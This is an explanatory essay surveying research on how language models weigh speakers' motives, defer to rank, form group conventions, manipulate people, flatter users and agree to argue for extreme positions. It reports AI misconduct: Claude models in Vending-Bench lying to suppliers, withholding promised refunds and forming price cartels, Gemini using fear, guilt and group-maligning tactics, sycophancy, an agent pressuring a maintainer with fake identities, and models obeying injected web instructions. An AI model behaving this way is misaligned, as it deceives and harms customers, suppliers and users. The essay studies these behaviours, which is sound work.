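A customer who understands salesmen gives little weight to a salesman's praise of a car, because he would probably praise a bad car too. To discount his praise by the right amount, she has to think about what he wants. How a person or model responds to influence is therefore evidence of how well they understand other people. Psychologists use the term vigilance for weighing what someone says in light of that person's motives and reliability.

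Vigilance has an advantage over persuasion as a test of understanding. A persuader can do well just by knowing many facts, but a listener who treats all speakers alike will either accept bad advice or reject good advice.

Whether a model gives way to pressure or resists it is, by itself, weak evidence of whether it understands the speaker's motives. An employee may see that her manager is wrong and agree anyway, and developers train chatbots to please their users, which can make them sycophantic. Someone who distrusts everybody will resist a salesman without understanding him. A better test is whether the model's trust in a speaker depends on the speaker's motives.

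### What a bonus does to a recommendation

Suppose someone urges you to get a particular credit card, and you learn that they will earn a bonus if you sign up. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, compared models' reactions to such advice with those of an ideally rational listener. The rational listener assumes that speakers care partly about the listener and partly about themselves:

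value of a sign-up to the speaker = *λ* × (listener's gain) + (1 − *λ*) × (speaker's gain)

A selfless speaker has a *λ* of 1 and a purely selfish one has a *λ* of 0. If the speaker can only recommend the card or keep quiet, then

P(recommend) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β* × value))

where *β* is how strongly the speaker's interests govern what they say. The listener then works backwards from the recommendation to the quality of the card.

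Here is an example with invented numbers. The card is equally likely to be $100 better or $100 worse for you than the alternatives. We count money in hundreds of dollars and set *β* to 3. A stranger with a *λ* of 0.2 stands to earn $100. If the card is good, a sign-up is worth 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1 to the stranger, who recommends it 95.3% of the time. If it is bad, a sign-up is still worth 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6, and the stranger recommends it 85.8% of the time. The probability that the card is good, given the recommendation, is

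0.953 / (0.953 + 0.858) = 0.53

so the advice is nearly worthless. The same calculation for other cases gives these probabilities:

| Speaker | No bonus | $100 bonus | $1,000 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close friend (*λ* = 0.8) | 92% | 87% | 51% |
| Stranger (*λ* = 0.2) | 65% | 53% | 50% |

A bonus of $100 ruins the stranger's advice but hardly affects the friend's. At $1,000, even the friend's advice tells you almost nothing.

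The researchers used four speakers (a romantic partner, a close friend, a neighbour and a stranger) and four bonuses from $0 to $1,000. They wrote similar scenarios about doctors recommending a drug and estate agents recommending a house. For each combination, a model rated the offer, how much the speaker cared about the listener, and how much the bonus would matter to the speaker. The researchers fed the last two ratings into the rational formula and checked whether its predictions matched the model's ratings of the offer.

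They matched well for the leading models without built-in reasoning, with correlations of 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.88 for Llama 3.3-70B, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.79 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These models' ratings correlated even more closely with those of human participants (0.92 to 0.94). Reasoning models did worse, with about 0.7 for o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when the recommendation was addressed to the model itself, but −0.14 when a user asked it about a recommendation the user had received.

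A high correlation shows that a model discounts the right speakers, but not that it discounts them enough. A model that took one point off for a large bonus could score as well as one that took off thirty. The questions also stated who was speaking and what they would earn, so the motive was hard to miss.

In another of the study's experiments, motives affected the models' answers even though nobody mentioned a bonus. Two players estimated the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow circles in a picture. The second player, who had a harder picture, could revise their answer after either getting advice from the first, which could be dishonest, or "spying" the first player's real answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved further towards spied answers than towards advice, as people do. They also moved further when the players shared a reward than when they competed. But when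 the models reasoned step by step, they usually moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player's number, whereas people moved 34% of the way for advice and 37% for spied answers.

### Real advertisements

Wu and colleagues then gave three of the models sponsored segments from 300 YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. The models rated the product, the value of the deal to the channel, and how much the channel cared about its viewers. The correlation with the rational formula ranged from −0.01 to 0.19 across twelve combinations of model and prompt.

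The researchers then added a sentence asking the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives for recommending the product. Correlations rose to between 0.03 and 0.31, and the improvement was statistically significant in eight of the twelve combinations. The reminder restored some vigilance, but it remained far below the level in the credit-card test. Even with the reminder, most combinations did worse on long segments than on short ones, which suggests that other material distracts models from the speaker's motives.

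But the material may explain part of the fall. The credit-card test compared a loving partner who earns nothing with a stranger who earns $1,000, while every YouTuber in the sample had a sponsor. When motives vary less, they explain less of the variation in ratings, even for a perfectly vigilant listener. A real advertisement also describes the product, and the formula doesn't include that description. The researchers compared models only with the formula in the YouTube test, so we don't know how people would have scored.

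Still, the effect of the reminder fits a pattern from the story tests, where Llama predicted behaviour much better after researchers reminded it what the character knew. Models can often reason about a motive or belief once something draws their attention to it, but advertisers have no reason to draw attention to their own motives.

### An adviser who wants you to fail

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto goals but can't pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Oktar and colleagues (2026) had one model play while another advised it. Five models took both roles on ten puzzles. The adviser received a correct solution from a planning program, so it didn't need to be good at Sokoban. The researchers told it either to help the player or to make the player fail. In a third condition, they also warned the player that the adviser might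 be malicious.

A player earned a point for succeeding despite bad advice or because of good advice, and lost one for failing because of bad advice or despite good advice. The vigilance score averages these points over all games in which the advice could have made a visible difference, so it runs from −1 to 1. For advisers, the table shows how often their malicious advice made a player fail a puzzle it could solve alone.

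| Model | Puzzles solved alone | Success as a malicious adviser | Vigilance, bad advice | Vigilance, good and bad advice | Vigilance, good and bad advice, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 73% | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | 55% | −0.52 | −0.42 | −0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 61% | −0.42 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 59% | −0.40 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | 43% | −0.36 | −0.07 | −0.06 |

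GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast were almost equally good at the puzzles. Judging by their scores, though, GPT-5 still solved about 88% of them with a malicious adviser, while Grok solved only about 24%. Grok could have solved nearly all of them by ignoring the adviser. Evidently, a model can be talked out of a solution even when it is able to solve the problem itself.

Robinson and colleagues conclude that puzzle-solving, persuasion and vigilance are three separate abilities. The evidence that vigilance is separate from puzzle-solving is good, but the evidence that it is separate from persuasion is weaker, because the same three models (GPT-5, Gemini and DeepSeek) lead on both. With only five models, that overlap could be chance, but so could the lack of a clear relationship between the other pairs of abilities. Claude's low score as a malicious adviser is also ambiguous, because it sometimes recommended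 the correct plan when told to mislead, which may have been reluctance or a mistake.

GPT-5's score doesn't show that it saw through the adviser, either. A model that can solve every puzzle alone could get a perfect score by ignoring all advice, or by checking each suggestion against the board without considering what the adviser wanted. Gemini made good use of honest advice (0.84), fell for malicious advice when it had no warning, and resisted much better once it had one. But no player got a warning about an honest adviser, so we can't tell whether a warned Gemini would have judged the advice or rejected all of it.

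When players resisted bad advice on puzzles they could solve alone, they wrote more reasoning than they did without an adviser, and when the advice misled them, they wrote less. This suggests that the successful players checked the advice while the others took it on trust, though harder puzzles or more convincing advice could also explain the pattern.

### Giving way to rank

Rank can affect a listener much as a bonus affects a speaker, by giving words a weight unrelated to whether they are true. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026), the study behind Vijjini's remarks quoted at the start, had pairs of models play people of unequal status, such as a principal and a teacher or a bishop and a priest. There were 14 such pairings, and human raters agreed that nearly all the characters differed in status.

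Some of the models reproduced habits of speech that psychologists have found in people. Leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than those they lead. First-person singular pronouns made up 1.7% of GPT-4.1's words when it played the senior character and 2.3% when it played the junior one, while plural ones made up 3.7% and 2.9%. GPT-5 and two Llama models showed the same pattern, but Qwen and Phi didn't. People of lower status also tend to adapt their style to their superiors'. The models resembled people less in this respect, because in most of them both characters adapted about equally.

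To test persuasion, the researchers took the opening of a persuasive conversation from an existing collection and gave it to either the senior or the junior character. The models then continued the conversation, and GPT-5 judged whether the other character was persuaded. They used a similar method to test requests that a model ought to refuse.

| Model | Persuaded by junior | Persuaded by senior | Complied with junior | Complied with senior |
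|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Phi-3-Med | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |

Every model gave way more often to the senior character. The exact gaps are uncertain because the paper's comparison of model sizes gives somewhat different figures for some of the same models (23.4% and 28.1% for Qwen). Other researchers have found that classic principles of influence from human psychology also make models more likely to comply with requests they should refuse.

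The senior and junior characters' arguments had only the opening in common. A model playing a principal may go on to argue more confidently than one playing a teacher, which could explain some of the senior character's advantage. The judge's errors may also have affected the result, since it agreed with human raters only about four times in five. Random errors would make the advantage look smaller, but a bias toward judging that teachers had given in to principals could make it look larger.

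Vijjini and colleagues also told models to show no authority bias. GPT-5's characters then gave way to seniors 1.8% of the time and to juniors 1.6%. The researchers treat the almost vanished gap as successful control, but the characters had nearly stopped being persuaded by anyone. A person who had learned to disregard rank would still listen to a good argument from a senior or a junior.

Another problem is that deference in this experiment may not show a failure of understanding. The researchers asked the models to play a teacher talking to a principal, and real teachers often defer to principals. A novelist who understood schools well might write the scene the same way. The experiment shows that models reproduce the effect of rank, but it doesn't test whether they would notice rank being used in place of reasons when making their own decisions.

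### Groups that settle on a convention

A group can also exert pressure without anyone intending it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, using groups of 24 copies of the same model. In each round, two copies met at random and each picked one of ten letters. They gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each copy remembered only its last five rounds, and the instructions described a game with a single partner and didn't mention a group.

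All four models tested nevertheless reached a convention in which every copy used the same letter, three of them within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 copies also reached one. Some letters won more often than others, even with models that showed no detectable preference in their first choice. The bias appeared after the copies had played some rounds. In one example with only the letters M and Q, a copy that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M 85% of the time. A copy that had played Q and then M, also without a match, went back to Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this can add up until every copy uses the same letter.

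The researchers then planted copies that always used another letter. If there were enough of them, the rest of the group abandoned its convention. Conforming is sensible here, because no letter is correct and the only aim is to match your partner. In the conformity that the psychologist Solomon Asch made famous in the 1950s, people go along with a group's answer even though they can see it is wrong. Wu and colleagues note that vigilance can help someone decide when to conform, but the letter game gives no reason to be vigilant.

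The models might just be repeating published findings about such games, rather than working out a convention together, since this research is probably in their training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, showed the game's rules to 14 models and asked what the rules reminded them of. Most recognised a coordination game and identified repeating a choice that has just worked as a good strategy. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

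In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that this knowledge wouldn't produce what they saw. Every model they asked thought it was playing against one partner. If each pair had stuck with the first letter that worked, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would never have agreed. A memorised outcome also wouldn't explain why a minority could overturn a convention, or why different models favoured different letters.

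This is convincing evidence against the idea that models follow a script for the whole group, but it doesn't show that they understand one another. In the second round of the example with two letters, copies repeated a choice after a success 99.4% of the time and switched after a failure 97.3% of the time. An agent can follow rules like these without any idea of what its partner thinks, and a mathematical model with very simple agents produced much the same rise to agreement. The group does form a real convention, but its members could create it without knowing that there is a group. In an earlier experiment with people, several participants said they had guessed that their partner had changed. It would be interesting to know whether a model ever notices such a change.

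### Understanding or an imprint of human text

All these patterns also appear in human writing, which often features wary customers, deferential juniors and people who go along with the majority. Vijjini and colleagues attribute the effects of rank on persuasion and compliance mainly to the first stage of training, on human text, because two later stages made little difference. This evidence is indirect, since they didn't test a model that had completed only the first stage.

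Models could understand social behaviour even if they learned about it from human text. People also learn about rank and salesmanship from others, and Barrie and Törnberg mention that economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcomes that theory predicts in coordination games. To separate understanding from imitation, they propose inventing a game that can't be in the training data, or strictly controlling that data. They doubt that disguising a familiar game would work, because models would still recognise its structure. They also mention looking inside the model, but leave open whether this would settle the question.

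It may be easier to find cases where the usual pattern leads to the opposite of the right inference. In the credit-card example, suppose the stranger would lose $100 if you signed up. Under the formula, the probability that the card is good is now 75%, up from 65% with no money involved, because a mostly selfish person who recommends something at their own expense probably has a good reason. A model that reasoned from the stranger's motive would therefore trust the stranger more, while one that had only learned to distrust advice with money attached would trust the stranger less. The study by Wu and colleagues didn't include this case, because its lowest bonus was zero.

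Rank allows a similar test. A head chef's opinion should count for more than a sous chef's on sauces but not on nuclear power. Researchers could keep the argument's wording the same, vary the speaker's rank and the topic, and ask a model for both its reply to the chef and its private opinion. Someone who understands pressure may well agree aloud but remain unconvinced. If the model's private opinion followed the chef's rank on every topic, that would look like an imprint. If only its reply did, the model would be distinguishing what a subordinate says from what a subordinate believes.

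## Do models use manipulative tactics without being told to, and do the tactics work?

In most persuasion experiments, researchers tell a model what to argue for and measure how much people's views change. This measures efficacy, which is how well the model's attempts at influence work, but not propensity, which is how often it makes them and by what means. Propensity matters because a model that could manipulate people very well but never did would be less worrying than one that made clumsy attempts in every conversation.

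*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both whether a model uses manipulative tactics without being told to and whether the tactics work. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, tested their company's own Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India.

### Policies, funds and sleeping tablets

Each participant faced one of three decisions. Some judged a public policy, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments. Others divided an imaginary sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady investment fund and a risky one. The rest chose between two food supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves 30% of users groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

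Participants rated their preference from 0 to 100, then learned more in one of three ways:

- *Told to manipulate.* They talked to Gemini, which had a hidden goal, such as making them prefer the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- *Hidden goal only.* They talked to Gemini, which had the same kind of goal but no instruction to use such tactics. The researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
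- *Cards.* They read a set of short arguments chosen to favour one side, without any AI.

After at least five exchanges, or after reading the cards, participants rated their preference again. They then made choices they believed were real, such as whether to sign a petition or give up part of their bonus. The researchers had invented the funds, the supplements and the group that asked for donations, and explained this at the end.

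The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts. "Changed sides" applies to people who started out against the promoted option. "Much firmer" applies to people who started out neutral or in favour, and means they moved at least half of the remaining distance to 100, for example from 60 to 80.

| Outcome | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | | | |
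| Changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Much firmer | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| **Finance** | | | |
| Changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Much firmer | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Asked to see an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Invested their bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| **Health** | | | |
| Changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Much firmer | 59% | 50% | 58% |
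| Asked to see an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Gave up bonus for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Gemini had its largest effects on beliefs about investments. It also got more people to invest their bonus and sign petitions than the cards did. The increase in donations could be due to chance, and people's behavior in the health experiments did not differ clearly between the groups.

The results may understate the risk in health because Gemini was compared with more persuasive cards there. The health cards took the form of reviews by other users and changed more minds than the cards in the other two domains. Participants also found Gemini repetitive and unhelpful when it discussed supplements. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safeguards on health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

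To judge whether the tactics work, we have to compare the two groups that talked to Gemini. Gemini's lead over the cards isn't evidence that manipulation works, because an honest persuader would also do better in a conversation than with six cards.

### More tactics, similar results

The researchers had a language model look for eight tactics in Gemini's messages about policy: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, blaming or maligning another group, making people doubt the sources around them, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of responses when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal. Fear, guilt and maligning were the most common.

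Gemini used manipulative tactics in about one response in eleven without being told to. It did have an instruction to win people over, though, and this seems to matter a great deal. In simulated conversations, where another model played the participant, the rate was 64.5% when the researchers told Gemini to manipulate, 22.3% when they gave it only the goal of winning the participant over, and 1.9% when they asked it just to help the participant decide.

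Gemini used manipulative tactics in more than three times as many responses about policy when told to, but it was hardly more successful. None of the four differences between the two policy groups is statistically significant. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that there is "no clean mapping" between how often a model manipulates and how well it succeeds, so evaluators should measure the two separately.

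That advice is sound, but the results don't show that the tactics are useless. The group that faced a model told to manipulate had the higher figure in all twelve rows of the table (before rounding). Three of the differences are significant, one for firmer views in finance and two for the measures of belief on health topics. A real gain of a few percentage points in the other nine rows could easily have gone undetected.

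The largest gains, in the health experiments, are the hardest to explain. The researchers counted tactics only in conversations about policy, so we don't know how many more Gemini used in conversations about supplements when it was told to manipulate people. Gemini may have been more persuasive simply because participants found it more helpful. Participants in the health experiments rated its helpfulness at 2.7 out of 5 when it had only a hidden goal and 3.2 when it had instructions to manipulate, while those who discussed policy rated it above 4 in both cases.

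Akbulut and colleagues also found that people changed their beliefs less often when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources. Gemini may have used fear and guilt when participants were already resisting, so the correlation doesn't show that these appeals backfire. The researchers didn't correct these results for the number of correlations they tested. Google DeepMind (2026) says that some tactics may be more likely to lead to harm but that the mechanisms need further research.

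The counts depend on the model that did the counting. It was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of borderline ones. People did no better at agreeing with one another about such cases. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, experts' agreement was 0.15 with the model and slightly below zero with laypeople. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably real, since the same model produced both figures, but either figure could be quite inaccurate.

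The three countries differed in every outcome. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the British and Americans differed from each other in 5 of 12. In the policy and health experiments, Indians were more willing to sign up for things and spend their bonus, but they were less likely to become much firmer in their views. These comparisons pool everyone in a country, including people who only read cards, so they don't show whether Gemini had more influence in one country than another. To test that, the researchers would have to subtract the effect of the cards in each country.

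If any of the eight tactics work, they don't require knowledge of the individual target. A persuader can frighten or flatter a stranger into conforming. The study therefore provides no evidence that Gemini's influence came from understanding its targets, although it wasn't designed to look for that.

### Lying to suppliers for a better price

Gemini's whole task was to change people's minds. A model with some other goal may still find that misleading people helps it along.

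In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, a model runs a simulated vending machine business, finding suppliers, setting prices and dealing with customers. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model was told to have as much money as possible in the bank after one simulated year. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, compared with $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $3,591 for GPT-5.2. Futurism adds that Claude started with $500 and that its result is an average over five runs.

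Nobody told Claude Opus 4.6 to cheat, but Anthropic's system card for the model (the report on tests and risks that a developer publishes with a release) describes price collusion and deception, according to *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card* (2026). Claude promised a refund to a customer who had bought an expired chocolate bar, then did not pay it. In a version of the test where several models ran competing vending machines, it organised a cartel to fix prices. The website Claude World reports that Claude also got a 40% discount from a supplier after falsely claiming to be a loyal customer who bought only from them.

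Claude may have used theory of mind to plan the lie to the supplier, since the lie works only if the supplier believes the claim and wants to keep a loyal customer. But it may also have repeated a common haggling tactic that must appear thousands of times in its training data. To distinguish these explanations, a test would need suppliers who respond differently, such as one who gives loyal customers worse prices because they won't leave.

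It is also unclear how much the dishonesty increased profits. Sherry reports in *An AI Ran a Simulated Vending Machine Business* that withholding refunds saved Claude hundreds of dollars but risked a backlash from customers. Claude's lead over Gemini was about $2,500, so most of it must have come from something other than withheld refunds, though the supplier's discount may have contributed. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 later competed, GPT-5.5 earned more, even though it quoted real prices to suppliers and paid refunds while Opus 4.7 did neither, but GPT-5.5 did take part in price cartels.

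Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 largely dropped manipulative tactics, but Claude Fable 5 resumed them. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a rival had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate his prices. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

These simulations give a model a narrow goal, and it may treat the simulated market as a game in which bluffing is allowed, so it might not behave the same way in real dealings. But a company might well give a real purchasing agent a similar instruction. After a similar test of a later model, TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* recommended that companies have a person review refused refunds and claims made to suppliers when they exceed set limits. In July 2026, AISI described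 test runs in which an agent used fake identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

### Sycophancy, or influence without a plan

A model can affect people's judgement without trying to get them to believe or do anything. One way is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Ordinary training can produce it. Developers ask people which of two replies they prefer, train a reward model to predict those preferences, and then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more common, which rewards agreement if people like being agreed with.

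Even a mild preference can become a strong habit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people choose a flattering reply over a candid one 60% of the time. In the standard approach, the reward model scores the flattering reply ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 higher. If training fully optimises that score, it multiplies the odds of flattery by

e^(0.405/*β*)

where *β* sets how strongly the developer penalises departures from the original model. With a *β* of 0.2, the odds rise about 7.6 times. A model that used to flatter users half the time would now do so 88% of the time.

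The model never has to predict how flattery will affect anyone, so this is close to what Ho and colleagues call habit.

Users' preferences continue to shape models after release. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* reports that OpenAI had to withdraw an update that made ChatGPT too agreeable. When GPT-5 came out, users complained that it was colder than its predecessor, and OpenAI made it friendlier.

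*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared people who got advice about a personal conflict from a sycophantic model with people who got it from a less sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic model were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict, but they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The effects appeared across a broad population, not only in vulnerable or inexperienced users.

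The sycophantic model's replies mentioned the other person less often and said less about that person's point of view. The researchers suggest that this may be why users became less willing to make up with that person, but they found the pattern in an exploratory analysis, which can't establish the cause. They also measured what people said they would do, so some who felt vindicated may still have apologised later.

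If the suggested explanation is right, the harm occurs because the model doesn't use the social understanding it has. A model that can infer what Sally believes could presumably also describe how the user's sister might see the quarrel. But a model trained to please the user is unlikely to do so unprompted, and a user who wants to be told she was right is unlikely to ask.

Most persuasion experiments would miss this kind of influence, because they measure movement towards a position that the researchers chose. A user might start out fairly sure that a quarrel was her sister's fault and end up certain, even though the model had no set position to argue for.

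Spiral-Bench, by the AI researcher Sam Paech, tests for the same problem in longer conversations. Kimi-K2 plays a trusting person who may be chasing a conspiracy theory or showing signs of mania. Each tested model has 30 conversations of 20 turns with this character. GPT-5 then grades whether the model calms the situation and contradicts harmful claims, or flatters the character and confirms the delusion. GPT-5 scored 87 out of 100 for safety, and a version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 22.4. Claude 4 Sonnet did worse than GPT-4o, the model that gave ChatGPT its reputation for being over-agreeable.

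GPT-5's first place is somewhat uncertain because GPT-5 was also the judge. But Anthropic's 2025 test of both companies' models supports the broader findings. In its simulations, every model except OpenAI's o3 showed some sycophancy. Neither test can show how the models would affect real users' beliefs.

### Willingness to argue for extreme positions

A model's ability to persuade matters much less if it refuses to try. The research organisation FAR.AI tests willingness separately from ability, by asking models to persuade a user on topics that range from the harmless (cake is better than pie) to recruitment for terrorism. *It's the Thought that Counts*, the 2025 paper that introduced the test, uses a judge model to score each message 1 for any attempt to persuade and 0 for none, whether or not the attempt works.

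Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) found in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* that models would often argue for a harmful belief or an illegal act when simply asked to. The same models almost always refused direct requests for help with a crime, so their safeguards apparently covered helping with crimes but not encouraging them. Even the most cautious model attempted persuasion on clearly harmful topics about a quarter of the time.

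Six months later, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) returned to the question with newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. They report that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever argued for clearly harmful positions. The two models also refused 15 to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on undermining human control of AI, where earlier models had almost never refused. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, including requests to promote violence and abuse. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had complied with 35% of the clearly harmful requests.

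The wording of the request explains only part of Gemini's result. The standard prompt includes two sentences that present the conversation as part of a research study and tell the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro still complied 75% of the time. The reasoning setting made more difference. Gemini complied with about 90% of clearly harmful requests on low and about 25% on high, while GPT-5.1 and Claude stayed near zero on both.

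Gemini 3 Pro is also the model that Akbulut and colleagues tested, so we can compare two senses of propensity in one system. It used manipulative tactics in fewer than one in ten responses when nobody asked for them, but it would argue for almost anything on request. The first result matters more to a company worried about what its chatbot does to ordinary users, and the second to someone worried about extremists or fraudsters using the chatbot.

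Two developers got close to complete refusal on the worst topics, so refusals are achievable. But whether a model agrees to recruit for a terrorist group doesn't show how well it could do it, so refusals aren't evidence about social understanding. Researchers can't ethically test this on people, so for the most extreme topics they have to infer efficacy from milder ones.

### How developers and evaluators measure manipulation

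Developers disagree about how much this matters. Several have published frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they watch for and what they will do if a model reaches a set threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind has added manipulation to its framework. But in April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, leaving it mainly to its rules on how models should behave and how people may use them.

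One argument for OpenAI's choice is that such frameworks are meant for catastrophes, and shifting people's views on a policy question by a few points isn't one. DeepMind's researchers reply in effect that small harms to individuals can add up across a society. They also count manipulation as a harm in itself, even if it fails, because it bypasses a person's ability to reason. The EU's AI Act is narrower and bans manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

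Researchers also disagree about whether Gemini 3 Pro manipulates people more effectively than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In its safety report on the newer model, Google said that the model attempted manipulation more often, but that there was no evidence it was more successful. Kowal and colleagues object that the average odds of changing someone's belief roughly doubled. For example, if 30% of people changed sides after talking to the old model, doubled odds would mean 46% with the new one. The experiment had too few participants to establish even a difference that large.

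Kowal and colleagues are right that the test is too imprecise to be reassuring. They also call greater effectiveness the most likely explanation, which is a reasonable best guess, but the data support it only weakly. The study of 10,101 people doesn't settle the question because it tested only the newer model.

Akbulut and colleagues argue that tests with simulated users can't measure successful manipulation, because it happens only when a real person changes their mind. But an experiment on thousands of people in three countries is slow and expensive, and a developer may release several models a year. Simulated tests are faster and cheaper, and they can show whether a new model uses manipulative tactics that the previous one didn't use.

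The start-up Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 to compare models from different companies on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that they cover "dark patterns", among other subjects. These are tricks such as hidden steering or ploys to keep a user talking. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings, which makes them a useful check on developers' own reports.

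However, the tracker's best-known figures on manipulation concern attacks on the models. They measure how often a model obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page or document, and range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. A low figure means that an attacker will find it hard to turn a company's agent against the company, but the agent might still lie to a customer about a refund.
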